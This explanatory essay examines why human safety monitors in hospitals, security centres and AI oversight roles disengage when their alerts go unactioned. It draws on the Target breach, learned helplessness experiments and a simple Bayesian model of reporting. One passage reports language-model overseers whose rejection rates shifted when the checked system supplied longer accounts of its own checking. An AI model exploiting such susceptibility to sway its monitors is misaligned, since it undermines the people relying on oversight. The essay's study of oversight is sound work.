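# Why human monitors disengage when their safety alerts are not acted on

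## What human monitors do and how an alert goes unactioned

A human monitor's job includes watching an automated system, or the people or processes it tracks, and reporting danger. Hospitals, power stations, network security centres and AI companies all employ monitors. Many monitors cannot remove a danger themselves, so they send an alert to a recipient, the person or body with the power to act on it. An alert has gone unactioned if the monitor sees no protective action afterwards. Disengagement is a lasting fall in the effort a monitor puts into watching, judging or reporting, and a long run of unactioned alerts is one suspected cause.

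Researchers have suggested several reasons why monitors might disengage when their alerts are not acted on. Monitors may learn that nothing they do makes a difference, and then fail to act even in situations where action would work (learned helplessness). They may judge, perhaps correctly, that a particular recipient will not act, and decide that alerting that person isn't worth the effort. They may be tired, or they may have been blamed for earlier alerts. Some monitors instead press harder, or resign. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratory psychology, hospitals and other workplaces, and no known experiment on people who monitor AI systems has varied whether recipients act on their alerts.

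### Who the monitors are

In hospitals, patients who need their heart rhythm watched but are not ill enough for intensive care wear a portable transmitter, which sends the trace to screens that may be in another part of the building. Many hospitals employ technicians or nurses to watch those screens and call the ward if they see a problem. *What Happened on Telemetry?* (Sandau and Funk, 2019) cites a national survey in which 61% of respondents worked at hospitals with monitor watchers. Of those respondents, 62% said the watchers sat away from the patients' unit, occasionally in a separate building.

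Companies monitor their computer networks in a similar way, through a security operations centre that collects logs and alarms from across the network. Front-line analysts sort these as they arrive. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes how analysts pass anything beyond their remit or skill up a tier, to colleagues who investigate in depth and can block the activity or deactivate an account. On social media, software flags possibly harmful posts, and a human reviewer, often at a subcontractor, decides on each one within seconds.

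The role is newer and less settled for AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening to reduce risk. It divides oversight into layers. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report in real time, a developer watches the system as a whole for a slow decline in accuracy, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* (Hallsworth) adds software engineers, some of whom now supervise dozens of AI agents instead of writing the code themselves.

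Monitors differ in how much they can do alone. A radiologist can correct the report, while a telemetry technician can only telephone someone. But a radiologist who notices that the model keeps making the same mistake also depends on someone else, because whoever maintains the model has to agree that it needs fixing.

### One alert, step by step

An alert involves five steps. A machine sends a signal, called an alarm, to the monitor. The monitor notices the alarm, judges whether it means danger, and reports it. The recipient of the report then responds or doesn't. When thieves stole customer data from the American retailer Target in 2013, the process reached the last step and failed there.

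Target had bought a $1.6 million detection tool from the security firm FireEye and had a team in Bangalore, India, watching its systems around the clock, according to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014). By 30 November the intruders had infected most of Target's tills, and that day they installed software to send the card data out of the network. FireEye's tool raised an alarm, and the Bangalore team notified the security centre at headquarters in Minneapolis. Around midnight on 2 December the intruders updated their software, which set off more alarms, and data began to leave the network. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) records that Target's officials testified they learned of the breach only when the Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December. The thieves took some 40 million card numbers and the personal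 details of up to 70 million customers.

What happened in Minneapolis is less clear. Kokulu and colleagues write that the main centre took no further action "for unknown reasons". Target's spokeswoman said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* that staff had evaluated the activity and "determined that it did not warrant immediate follow up". The Senate staff thought people in Minneapolis might have taken the warning for a false alarm if the system was constantly producing alerts. Unless Minneapolis wrote back, the Bangalore analysts could not tell which explanation was right. The published accounts cover the malware and the money but not how the analysts reacted to the inaction, so the Target case illustrates how an alert goes unactioned but provides no evidence about motivation.

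### What silence can mean

The recipient may never have read the alert. Sandau and Funk describe a technician who saw a 78-year-old patient's heart slowing and telephoned the ward. The nurse was busy with another patient, so the technician waited on hold while the trace on the screen went flat. He rang back and nobody answered. He wondered whether the staff were already treating her or whether the flat trace was false. By then a nurse had found her on a morning check, unprompted by his call, and had started resuscitation, but the patient died.

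In other cases, the recipient reads the alert but does not act on it. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) reports on 1,196 electronic alerts about critical scan results at a US Veterans Affairs facility. Clinicians left 217 of them unopened for two weeks. After four weeks, 92 of the 1,196 had no timely follow-up, and clinicians had opened about 71 of those 92. Opening an alert made surprisingly little difference, since 7.3% of opened alerts lacked timely follow-up, compared with 9.7% of the rest. Alerts sent to two clinicians had about twice the odds of lacking timely follow-up, perhaps because each clinician left the matter to the other. Nearly all of the neglected results eventually led to further tests or treatment, so it is unlikely that many clinicians had deliberately decided not to act. Overload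 is a more plausible reason. In the focus groups for *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, clinicians said they received large numbers of alerts and believed many were unnecessary.

A recipient may also consider an alert and reject it for a reason, as Target says its staff did. Rejections can be correct, and when danger is rare most of them probably are. In an invented example, a good monitor sees 1,000 suspicious events in a month, of which 10 are dangerous. The monitor reports 9 of the 10 and wrongly reports only 5% of the 990 harmless ones. The recipient gets about 50 false alerts and 9 true ones, so a recipient who rejects an alert will be right more than five times in six. Whether it is wise to reject them depends on how much harm a missed danger does compared with a needless response.

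FireEye's tool could delete suspect software by itself, but Target's security team had switched that function off. Two outside experts told the Inquirer that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the tool sometimes misjudged harmless data and could halt email and web traffic. They also thought Target probably received hundreds of such alarms a day. This one carried only the generic label "malware.binary". A former employee told the Star Tribune, the Minneapolis newspaper, that the centre saw between 10,000 and 50,000 warnings daily. However, Target's antivirus software had implicated the same server around 28 November, and FireEye's alarms recurred with each new installation, so the evidence was growing. False alarms may also not be the whole explanation. None of the 18 security analysts and managers whom Kokulu and colleagues interviewed rated false positives a major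 issue, though five had significant concerns about the volume of unfiltered data.

Finally, the recipient may have acted without telling the monitor. Clinicians never opened 217 of the scan alerts, but roughly 196 of those still led to timely follow-up, presumably because the clinician had found the result by another route. A radiologist checking read receipts would have counted all of them as ignored. In the 2025 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service, 38.98% of respondents did not agree that they get feedback about changes made in response to reported errors and incidents. The charity Patient Safety Learning singles out this result as likely to reduce motivation. The figure doesn't show whether changes were not made or just not announced, and staff can't tell which happened.

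The monitor should draw a different conclusion in each case. If nobody reads the alerts, the channel is broken and another one may work. If the recipient reads them but does nothing, the recipient needs reminding or replacing. If the recipient rejects them for good reasons, the monitor could reasonably start requiring more evidence before reporting. If the recipient acts on them without saying so, the monitor should keep reporting as before. A monitor who hears nothing and decides that reporting is pointless might be right about the recipient or badly wrong.

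### Where effort can fall

Disengagement can affect watching, judging or reporting. One technician may look at the screens less often. Another may still look but no longer work out what an odd trace means. A third may know what it means but not call anyone to report it.

*Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies of how ward staff handle patients who are getting worse, and found failures at all of these points. In a study of five hospitals, only 17% of patients had complete records of vital signs and staff reviews after major surgery. In another, 43% of the measurements taken in the 48 hours before patients moved to intensive care amounted to a critical warning score, but staff had calculated the score correctly for just 1% of measurements. Across nine studies, staff called the emergency team late or not at all for between 21% and 57%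 of the patients whose recorded signs met the criteria for calling. Workload, missing equipment and hierarchy all played a part, so these figures show where monitoring fails but are not evidence that staff had given up.

In the review, wards with automated monitoring kept more complete records of vital signs than ordinary wards (96% against 74%), but their staff failed to call the team more often (81% against 53%). Part of this difference may be an artefact, because researchers count a failure only where the record shows that a patient met the criteria, and fuller records will show more such patients. Even so, better monitoring did not come with better reporting.

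Researchers who study detection describe a human monitor by two quantities. Sensitivity (d') is how well the monitor tells dangerous events from harmless ones, and the reporting threshold (c) is how much evidence the monitor requires before sending an alert. For example, a flat line on a heart monitor may mean a stopped heart or a loose electrode. Sensitivity is how well the technician can tell which it is, and the threshold is how sure the technician has to be before calling the ward. Estimating either quantity requires counts of false alerts as well as correct ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same two measures for people who look for errors and unfairness in the output of AI systems.

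A technician who stops watching closely loses sensitivity, because a stopped heart and a loose electrode look alike at a glance. A technician who still watches closely but no longer expects the ward to respond may keep full sensitivity and raise the threshold for sending an alert. Both will miss real emergencies. Rest or better screens might help the inattentive technician but would do little for the discouraged one. The discouraged technician will also send fewer false alerts, which a manager who counts only false alerts could easily mistake for improvement.

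*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how far an overseer's threshold can move, although its overseers were AI models. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. The experiment varied how the evidence was labelled and how detailed an account of the recommender's own checking accompanied it, while keeping the evidence itself the same. Together the models caught over 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew longer, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, without getting better at the task. A discouraged human would presumably shift in the opposite direction and raise fewer alerts.

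### Power and intentions

A monitor needs more than the ability to spot danger to be useful. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person overseeing an AI system must meet four conditions to be effective. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough to see the risk and what would reduce it. The third is self-control, which someone severely short of sleep or numbed by a dull job may lack. The fourth is fitting intentions, which roughly means wanting to reduce the risk. On their view, the first three together make a person morally responsible, and adding the fourth makes that person an effective overseer.

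Unactioned alerts first call into question the monitor's causal power. Sterz and colleagues hold that a mere observer lacks this power, as does a person with "pseudo-options", who only seems able to influence the system. Their examples include a broken stop button and a workplace that by default takes no account of what the overseer does. A monitor whose recipient never reads the alerts is in the same position. Gaube and colleagues consider the most serious fault of badly designed oversight to be that it can leave people with "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". If the recipient reads every alert but rejects most of them, the monitor still has some power, because the next alert could change what happens. Where many alerts are false, that may be as much power as a monitor should have.

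The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, discusses these four conditions in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) and gives cases where one was missing. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Polish job advisers could formally override a system that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff had the power and understanding to step in, but their targets rewarded the number of notices, and many staff processed them without proper review.

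In the Australian case, management distorted intentions directly. Unactioned alerts might do so more slowly, since it is hard to keep wanting to reduce a risk for years if nothing one reports seems to reduce it. Sterz and colleagues list motivation among the things that sustain fitting intentions, self-control and knowledge of the situation, so a monitor who loses motivation may also lose self-control and knowledge of the situation, as well as the will to report. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but, as Hallsworth complains, does not address whether the people who provide it will be motivated to do so.

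## Learned helplessness

Learned helplessness is a failure to act that follows experience of uncontrollable events and persists even when action would work. Suppose a telemetry technician has spent two years phoning a ward that never seemed to respond, and the ward then appoints a nurse who picks up at once. A technician who had only given up on the old staff should start calling again after a few good experiences. One with learned helplessness would stay quiet, or would call once, get help, and still not expect help the next time. This explanation for disengagement is worrying because replacing the unresponsive recipient would not be enough to fix the problem. But the evidence for learned helplessness comes mainly from experiments with electric shocks and loud noises, which are very different from a monitor's work.

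### Dogs, shocks and control

Research on learned helplessness began in the 1960s, when Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, found by accident that dogs that had received unavoidable shocks later failed to escape shocks they could easily have escaped. As Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recall in *From helplessness to controllability*, two other students in the laboratory, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, set out to learn whether the shocks themselves or the lack of control over them caused this failure.

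In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) describe their 1967 experiment, which separated these possibilities using three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group hung in a hammock and could end each shock by pressing a panel with the nose. Each dog in the matched group received the same shocks as a partner in the escape group, and the shocks stopped only when the partner pressed its panel. Pressing its own panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks. A day later, each dog went into a two-compartment box, where it could end the shock by jumping the barrier between the compartments. The escape group and the unshocked group jumped readily, but six of the eight matched dogs never escaped. The escape and matched groups had received identical shocks, so the difference between them had to come from whether the dogs could control the shocks.

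Each group had only eight dogs, but the laboratory saw the same pattern in about 150 dogs that it studied between 1965 and 1969 after they had received inescapable shock. Roughly two thirds never learned to escape, the other third behaved normally, and none fell in between. About 5% of dogs with no earlier shocks also failed to learn. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' experiences before they reached the laboratory explained both the resistant third and the failing 5%.

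They inferred three deficits, one of which was motivational: the animals stopped trying. A typical dog ran about for half a minute on the first trial, then lay down and whined, and it gave up sooner on each later trial. The dogs were physically able to jump, since those that had sat through repeated shocks often bounded across the box when someone opened the door at the end of the session.

The cognitive deficit was that the animals had trouble learning from success. An untreated dog that escaped once went on to escape every time. About a third of the dogs with a history of inescapable shock also escaped once in the early trials, but then went back to sitting through the shocks. This may be the more important deficit for monitors, because one alert with a good result might not get a discouraged monitor to re-engage.

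The emotional deficit was greater distress. Rats that could not control shocks developed more stomach ulcers and lost more weight than rats that received the same shocks but could stop them. A well-known earlier experiment on monkeys found the reverse. The "executive" monkeys, which had control, died of ulcers. However, the experimenters had given control to the four monkeys that started pressing the lever soonest, and those may already have been the most excitable animals.

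Maier and Seligman explained this as a kind of learning. The animal learns that the shock is equally likely to stop whatever it does, and it expects this to continue. It then has less reason to try, and if its actions do start to work, the old expectation makes this harder to notice.

### Noise and puzzles

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, adapted the design for people. He recruited 96 psychology students and played two thirds of them 30 bursts of a loud tone, telling them they could do something to stop it. For half of these students, pressing a button did stop the tone. For the other half, nothing worked, and each burst lasted the full five seconds. The remaining third skipped this stage. Everyone then moved to another table for 18 trials with a sliding knob. Moving the knob to one end stopped the tone on one trial, and moving it to the other end stopped it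 on the next.

Students who had been unable to stop the first tone failed to stop the second on over half of the trials. Students whose button had worked failed on 13%, and those who had skipped the first stage failed on 11%. About a third of the students without control never stopped the second tone three times in a row, compared with 8% of the others.

Hiroto also told half the students that the knob task depended on skill and the other half that it was a guessing game. Students told it was a guessing game were slower to respond, whatever had happened at the first table. So were students whose answers to an earlier questionnaire suggested that they attributed events to luck. But neither factor increased the number of failures to escape. Among the students whose button did nothing, those who believed in their own control pressed it a median of 21 times, compared with 5.5 for those who believed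 in luck.

The experiment had a flaw, because the students without control might have done worse from hearing more noise. They heard five seconds per trial, while students with a working button heard 1.4 seconds on average. Hiroto replied that both groups rated the noise about equally unpleasant, at around 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, resolved the problem by matching the duration of the noise across groups, and got the same result.

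Hiroto and Seligman also tested whether helplessness spreads from one kind of task to another. In four parallel experiments, each with 24 students, they exposed students to either uncontrollable noise or insoluble puzzles, then tested them on either escaping noise by sliding a knob or solving anagrams. Uncontrollable noise made students worse at anagrams, and insoluble puzzles made them worse at escaping noise. Insoluble puzzles did not reliably make students worse at anagrams until the experiment was repeated with four puzzles instead of three and only eight students in each group. That result deserves less weight than the other three because it appeared only on a second attempt with more puzzles.

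Students who had faced uncontrollable noise or unsolvable puzzles reported more frustration than those who had control (4.5 versus 2.2 on the seven-point scale), but they did not report trying any less than the other groups in either part of the experiment. This complicates the idea that they had stopped trying. They may not have noticed their effort falling, or their difficulty may have been in learning rather than in motivation. If the same is true of monitors, asking them whether they still make an effort may not reveal helplessness.

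These experiments do not explain why one person gives up on a single task while another gives up on everything. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned helplessness in humans*, proposed that it depends on how people explain their failure. They distinguished internal causes from external ones, lasting causes from temporary ones, and causes that affect many situations from those that affect only one. A technician who thinks "they're short of staff tonight" blames something temporary and specific, and can be expected to try again tomorrow. One who thinks "nobody in this hospital listens to technicians" blames something lasting and broad, and may stop calling any ward. One who thinks "I'm no good at reading these traces" will also lose self-esteem, and may come to doubt sound judgements.

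This revision fits monitors well, because they are rarely told why an alert was not acted on and have to supply their own explanation. It also makes helplessness harder to predict, because two people can go through the same series of unanswered alerts, explain them differently, and end up in different states. An observer who learns their explanations only afterwards can make almost any outcome fit the theory.

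### How much control is no control?

Monitors rarely face anything as absolute as a disconnected button, so it is important to be exact about what "no control" means. Contingency is how much an action changes the chance of an outcome, compared with not acting. For a monitor it is:

Contingency = P(hazard fixed | alert) − P(hazard fixed | no alert)

The first term is the probability that someone fixes the hazard if the monitor sends an alert, and the second is the probability that someone fixes it without an alert.

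If a factory's maintenance staff fix 20% of hazards on their regular rounds and never read the monitor's alerts, a hazard has the same 20% chance of being fixed with or without an alert. The contingency is therefore zero, though one alert in five will still seem to work. In a second factory, nobody fixes anything unprompted, but the recipient acts on 5% of alerts, so the contingency is 5% minus 0%, or 0.05. The second monitor sees no action on 95 of every 100 alerts and may well feel worse off than the first, but those 100 alerts remove five hazards that would otherwise have remained.

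Under Maier and Seligman's definition, an outcome is uncontrollable only if the two probabilities are equal for everything the subject could do. The outcome at the second factory doesn't meet that definition. Whether a 5% chance justifies the trouble of reporting depends instead on the expected value of an alert.

People may also act on most alerts even when that action depends little on what the monitor does. In the scan-result study by Singh and colleagues, over 90% of alerts had timely follow-up whether or not clinicians opened them. The rate was only 2.4 percentage points higher for opened alerts, and because the study was not an experiment, that difference may not be the effect of opening them.

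Monitors cannot easily judge contingency, which is how much an alert changes the chance that a hazard gets fixed. If a recipient acts on 5% of alerts, a monitor who sends 20 has about a 36% chance of seeing no action at all (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). The chance of seeing no action falls below 5% only after 59 alerts. The chance of a fix without an alert is even harder to learn, because the monitor would have to leave some hazards unreported and watch what happened, which a conscientious monitor never does. Where recipients act without telling the monitor, contingency may be high while the monitor sees no sign of it.

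Monitors' beliefs about their control may therefore matter more than the control they actually have. In Maier and Seligman's theory, the true contingency between actions and outcomes affects behaviour only through the expectation that the animal or person forms. They cite experiments by David Glass and Jerome Singer in which students worked through an unpleasant mixture of office noise and foreign speech. Some students had a button that they believed would stop the noise, but were asked not to use it. None of them pressed it, yet they did as well on later tasks as students who could actually turn the noise off. Monitors might likewise keep performing well if they wrongly believe they have control, and might do worse if they wrongly believe they have none.

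### Other reasons an animal might sit still

Critics of learned helplessness theory argued that a dog might sit through shocks for simpler reasons than a belief that effort is pointless. Some of those reasons have parallels among human monitors.

One was accidental punishment. Bracewell and Black suggested in 1974 that struggling while restrained makes a shock hurt more, so the animal learns to hold still and carries this habit into the next situation. When they deliberately punished rats for moving, the rats later took 9.1 seconds on average to escape, compared with 2.4 seconds for untreated rats. But inescapable shock under restraint produced a delay of 21.5 seconds, so punishment of this strength accounted for only part of the effect. Maier had already run a stronger test in 1970, by training dogs to end shocks by keeping almost perfectly still. These dogs were slow to start jumping the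 barrier, but every one of them learned to do it. Half of the dogs that had received the same shocks without control never learned in 12 days of testing. Overmier and Seligman also found that dogs became helpless even if a paralysing drug had stopped them from moving during the shocks, when they could not have been punished for struggling. (Blame for human reporters is a different matter, which needs its own evidence.)

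Glazer and Weiss proposed learned inactivity, an explanation that relies on reward instead. An animal thrashes about when a shock begins and then quietens, so a long shock usually ends while the animal is still. The end of the shock rewards the animal for keeping still, as if stillness had stopped it.

Jay Weiss and colleagues proposed a third explanation, which involved no learning. In their account, severe uncontrollable shock lowers the brain's supply of norepinephrine, a chemical needed for movement, so the animal can manage only limited activity. Weiss's group made rats swim for a few minutes in water at 2°C, which also depletes norepinephrine, and half an hour later the rats were poor at escaping shock. A swim at 28°C, over which the rats had just as little control, had no such effect. Rats first tested 48 hours after the cold swim performed normally. The result hardest to reconcile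 with helplessness was that rats given 14 sessions of inescapable shock or cold water coped better than rats given one, presumably because their brains had adapted. If depletion were the right explanation, helplessness would resemble fatigue, and rest would cure it.

Maier and Seligman's best reply came from experiments that kept the effort constant and changed only how clearly the action was linked to its result. Rats with a history of inescapable shock failed to learn that crossing a box twice would end a shock. They learned as well as other rats if the current paused for one second after the first crossing, although they had just as far to run. They could also learn to cross once if the shock stopped immediately, but did badly if it stopped a second later, a delay that hardly affected rats without that history. Stiffness or exhaustion cannot easily explain these results. If people are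 similar, monitors may struggle to learn that their alerts work, because a visible result may take days or weeks.

Researchers also disputed how long the effect lasted. In 1976 Maier and Seligman argued that depletion could not explain it because rats were still failing to escape a week after a single session. But *The time course of learned helplessness, inactivity, and nociceptive deficits in rats*, a later paper by Maier, Coon and colleagues, reported that the failure to escape disappeared within 48 hours. Inescapable shock also reduced the rats' unlearned movement around the box, and this recovered over the same period, so at least some of what researchers had described as helplessness was probably inactivity.

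Most earlier tests measured how quickly an animal escaped, but a rat that moves less will be slow whether or not it has learned anything. In 1980 Jackson, Alexander and Maier devised a choice-escape test to separate moving less from failing to learn. They put rats in a Y-shaped maze where only a turn in a particular direction would end the shock. A sluggish rat would take longer to reach an arm of the maze, but it should choose the correct arm as often as any other rat. A rat that could not connect its actions with their results would make more wrong turns, however fast it ran. Rats that had earlier received inescapable shock made more wrong turns than rats that had been able to escape or had received no shock, so they had difficulty learning as well as moving less.

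The same distinction applies when only one of a monitor's two recipients ever acts on alerts. A monitor who is merely worn out will send fewer alerts but should send them to that recipient, whereas a helpless monitor may not notice which recipient responds.

### The 2016 reversal

In *Learned helplessness at fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman reversed the theory they had founded. They concluded that passivity is an unlearned, default response to prolonged aversive events, and that animals learn that they have control.

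The new account rests on studies of the rat brain. Prolonged shock activates serotonin-producing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem, and these cells inhibit escape. The medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, quiets them if it detects that the animal's actions are working. Baratta and colleagues describe two supporting experiments, in which the rats' later behavior depended on prefrontal activity rather than on whether they had controlled the shocks. In one, researchers silenced the prefrontal region while rats turned a wheel to end shocks. The rats turned the wheel as well as ever, but later behaved as if they had never had control. In the other, researchers activated the region during inescapable shock, and those rats later escaped normally.

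The new account also explains why helplessness in animals usually lasts only two or three days. The change in the serotonin cells wears off after a few days. Earlier experience of control protects rats for much longer. Rats that had been able to end shocks in adolescence still resisted the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later. Experience of control also protected rats against other kinds of adversity, such as defeat by another rat.

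Most of this work used male rats, and when researchers tested females, control over shocks did not protect them. The females learned to turn the wheel just as well but relied on a brain system for habits, which does not track whether an action causes its result. It is uncertain which part of the human brain corresponds to the relevant region in rats. The reversal is hard to reconcile with the human experiments, because insoluble puzzles impaired the students' performance even though a few minutes of puzzles is hardly a prolonged aversive event. People may also become passive because they explicitly believe that nothing will work, which the rat experiments can't capture.

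On the original theory, each unactioned alert adds to a monitor's sense of powerlessness, so the effect depends on how many accumulate. On the revised theory, it depends on whether the monitor has ever had clear experience of an alert that worked. If two technicians each send 50 alerts without any response, the one who trained on a ward that responded to alerts should cope better than the one who was ignored from the start.

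The revised theory also makes lasting disengagement harder to explain. If passivity fades within days of distress, a monitor should largely recover during a two-week holiday. A monitor who stays disengaged for months must either be continually facing new distress or have stopped for another reason, such as having made up their mind about the recipient.

### Do monitors meet the conditions?

The argument that alerts nobody acts on cause learned helplessness depends on three premises: being ignored is aversive enough to produce helplessness, monitors really lack control, and their passivity spreads to tasks where action would work.

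The laboratory evidence on aversiveness mildly supports the argument. Students became passive after a tone that they rated as only moderately unpleasant, and those who struggled with insoluble puzzles reported more frustration than those who heard inescapable noise. Uncontrollability can therefore have some effect without anything like an electric shock. However, *Learned Helplessness* implied that the physical strength of the stimulus should not matter much, whereas a University of Adelaide thesis, *The Effects of Stimulus Intensity and Task Complexity on Learned Helplessness*, reports that how badly people performed depended on the intensity of the sounds and the order in which they came.

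How distressing it is to be ignored also varies a great deal. Most people would find it terrible to wait on hold while a patient's trace went flat, as the technician in the previous section did. A security analyst whose ninth report of the day goes unanswered may barely notice. Another limitation of the experiments is that the participants suffered the noise or shock themselves, whereas a monitor's failure usually hurts someone else. Watching that happen might be worse than hearing a loud tone, but a monitor at a distant screen might never learn of it.

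The premise that monitors lack control looks weak. A student in Hiroto's experiment had only one button, which did nothing, whereas a monitor whose messages go unread can telephone, write to someone more senior or walk over to the ward. Few recipients ignore everything, and a recipient who acts on one alert in twenty leaves the monitor with some control. Failure was also much more obvious in the laboratory than it is in most workplaces. In the experiments by Hiroto and Seligman, a red light came on after each burst of noise to show students that they had not stopped it, whereas a monitor usually gets no reply, which may mean several things.

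The premise is easier to defend as a claim about what the monitor believes. A monitor may feel powerless because recipients act on alerts without telling the monitor, or because 20 alerts in a row happened to fail. Both the original theory and the Glass and Singer experiments suggest that this belief alone could do harm. But in these cases the belief is mistaken, and accurate information might correct it, although a monitor with learned helplessness would be slower to take that information in.

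The experiments show that passivity can spread from one task to another. Dogs carried it from a hammock to a box, and students carried it from noise to anagrams. But the students did both tasks in one session and, as Hiroto and Seligman acknowledge, clearly saw them as parts of the same experiment. Nobody tested whether the students were less persistent after they left the building. For monitors, whose jobs last for years, the corresponding claim would be that a technician ignored by one ward becomes passive towards another ward, or towards work unrelated to alerts. The theory about people's explanations for failure implies that this should happen only to those who blame a broad cause. Testing whether passivity spreads to new tasks is one way to distinguish helplessness from rival explanations.

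The closest workplace evidence is about feelings of power and was not designed to test helplessness. In *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, Morrison and See summarise three studies they ran with Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. People who felt they had little power compared with others at work were more likely to keep important concerns to themselves. This effect was much weaker among those who thought their supervisor was open to input.

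The link between powerlessness and silence is what we would expect if some staff had learned helplessness. But feeling junior is different from having reported hazards and seen nothing happen, and the summary includes no measure of whether earlier concerns were acted on. Staff with little power may also stay silent because a powerful colleague could retaliate.

The finding about supervisors is some evidence against helplessness in the strict sense. Helpless staff should be slow to respond even to a supervisor who is willing to listen, just as the dogs stayed put when they could have jumped. Staff who had made a judgement about a particular recipient should speak up when that person seems receptive, which is closer to what the three studies found. The studies don't rule out helplessness, though, because employees with an open supervisor may never have had a long run of concerns ignored, and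 so may have had nothing to recover from.

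## The judgement that reporting is futile

Monitors may also judge reporting futile and stop sending alerts because they believe that a particular recipient won't act and that another alert isn't worth the trouble. Unlike someone with learned helplessness, a monitor who believes this should start reporting again after seeing that the recipient has improved. But a monitor who has stopped reporting may never see the improvement.

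### When an alert is worth sending

Suppose an alert costs the monitor 1 unit of effort, and getting the hazard fixed is worth 4 units to the monitor. The alert is worth sending if:

Chance of action × benefit > cost

With these numbers, the chance of action has to be above 25%. This assumes that nobody fixes anything without an alert. Otherwise, the threshold applies to the contingency, which is how much an alert raises the chance of action.

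The monitor doesn't know how likely the recipient is to act on an alert and has to estimate it. Statisticians often describe a belief about an unknown probability with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like running counts of successes and failures. A monitor who starts with a Beta(4,1) belief is roughly as confident as someone who has seen four alerts succeed and one fail, and expects the recipient to act on 4/5, or 80%, of alerts. Each new alert adds one to the first parameter if the recipient acts on it and one to the second if not. After n unactioned alerts in a row, the estimate is therefore 4/(5 + n).

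| Unactioned alerts in a row | Estimated chance of action | Expected gain from the next alert | How sure the monitor must be that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | +2.20 | 31% |
| 3 | 50% | +1.00 | 50% |
| 6 | 36% | +0.45 | 69% |
| 11 | 25% | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | 24% | −0.06 | No alert is worth sending |

After 11 alerts have gone unactioned, sending another exactly breaks even. If the twelfth is also ignored, the monitor's estimate of the chance that an alert will be acted on falls to 4/17, about 24%, and the monitor stops reporting. This is a fairly sensible conclusion from the evidence, and the monitor need not be tired or frightened to reach it.

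The third column assumes that the monitor is certain of the danger. Usually the monitor isn't, and an alert about a harmless event achieves nothing. The last column shows how sure the monitor has to be for an alert to be worthwhile, which is the cost divided by the product of the benefit and the chance of action. This threshold rises from 31% to 100% as unactioned alerts accumulate, so the monitor reports only the obvious cases for a while and then stops reporting. Sensitivity need not change at first, but a monitor who has stopped reporting has little reason to look closely at the screen and may eventually stop watching properly too.

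How long a monitor keeps reporting depends heavily on the stakes. If fixing the hazard is worth 40 units instead of 4, the break-even chance falls to 2.5%, and the same monitor stops reporting only after 156 unactioned alerts. If futility is the cause, monitors should therefore stop reporting minor hazards long before serious ones. Past experience also matters. A veteran with a Beta(40,10) belief also expects the recipient to act 80% of the time, but needs 111 unactioned alerts before the estimate falls below 25%. The revised theory of learned helplessness likewise implies that earlier success protects people against helplessness, so finding that veterans persist longer would not favour either explanation.

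These numbers are invented. Few monitors calculate anything, and the explanation doesn't require them to. It assumes that people send fewer alerts as they become less confident that the recipient will act, especially if alerts take a lot of effort or the hazard is minor. It also assumes that monitors care about the patients or customers who get most of the benefit. A monitor who didn't care about them would see almost no benefit to justify the effort of an alert, and might stay silent even if the recipient reliably acted.

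### How silence keeps itself going

Suppose that after the monitor stops reporting, a new recipient takes over who would act on 90% of alerts. The monitor's estimate stays at 24%, because only an alert can produce new evidence and the monitor isn't sending any. A single success would raise the estimate to 5/18, about 28%, and the monitor would resume reporting. Meanwhile the new recipient receives no alerts and may conclude that there are no problems to report.

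Bad luck can also make a monitor give up, even if the recipient never changes. Suppose a recipient acts on 30% of alerts, which is enough to make reporting worthwhile in this example. A monitor with the Beta(4,1) starting belief stops once the number of unactioned alerts exceeds three times the number of acted-on alerts by 12. Each alert raises this excess by one with probability 0.7 or lowers it by three with probability 0.3. If r is the chance that the excess ever rises by one, then r = 0.7 + 0.3r⁴, which gives r ≈ 0.8795. The chance that it ever rises by 12 is r¹², or about 21%, so given enough time, roughly one monitor in five would give up for good on a recipient who was worth alerting.

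Monitors who expect too little of a recipient may stop sending alerts, and then they can't find out that they were wrong. Those who expect too much keep sending alerts, so experience corrects them. Over the years, a workplace could therefore accumulate people who are too pessimistic.

Giving up after 12 alerts is reasonable only for a monitor who looks no further than the next alert. The thirteenth alert has an expected loss of only 0.06 units, and it might reveal that the recipient has improved. If 100 more hazards are on the way and the recipient would now act on 90% of alerts, a monitor who stays silent forgoes about 260 units. An occasional test alert would then be worth sending even if there were only a 1% chance that someone better had taken over. Economists and statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machine, whose odds a gambler can learn only by continuing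 to play.

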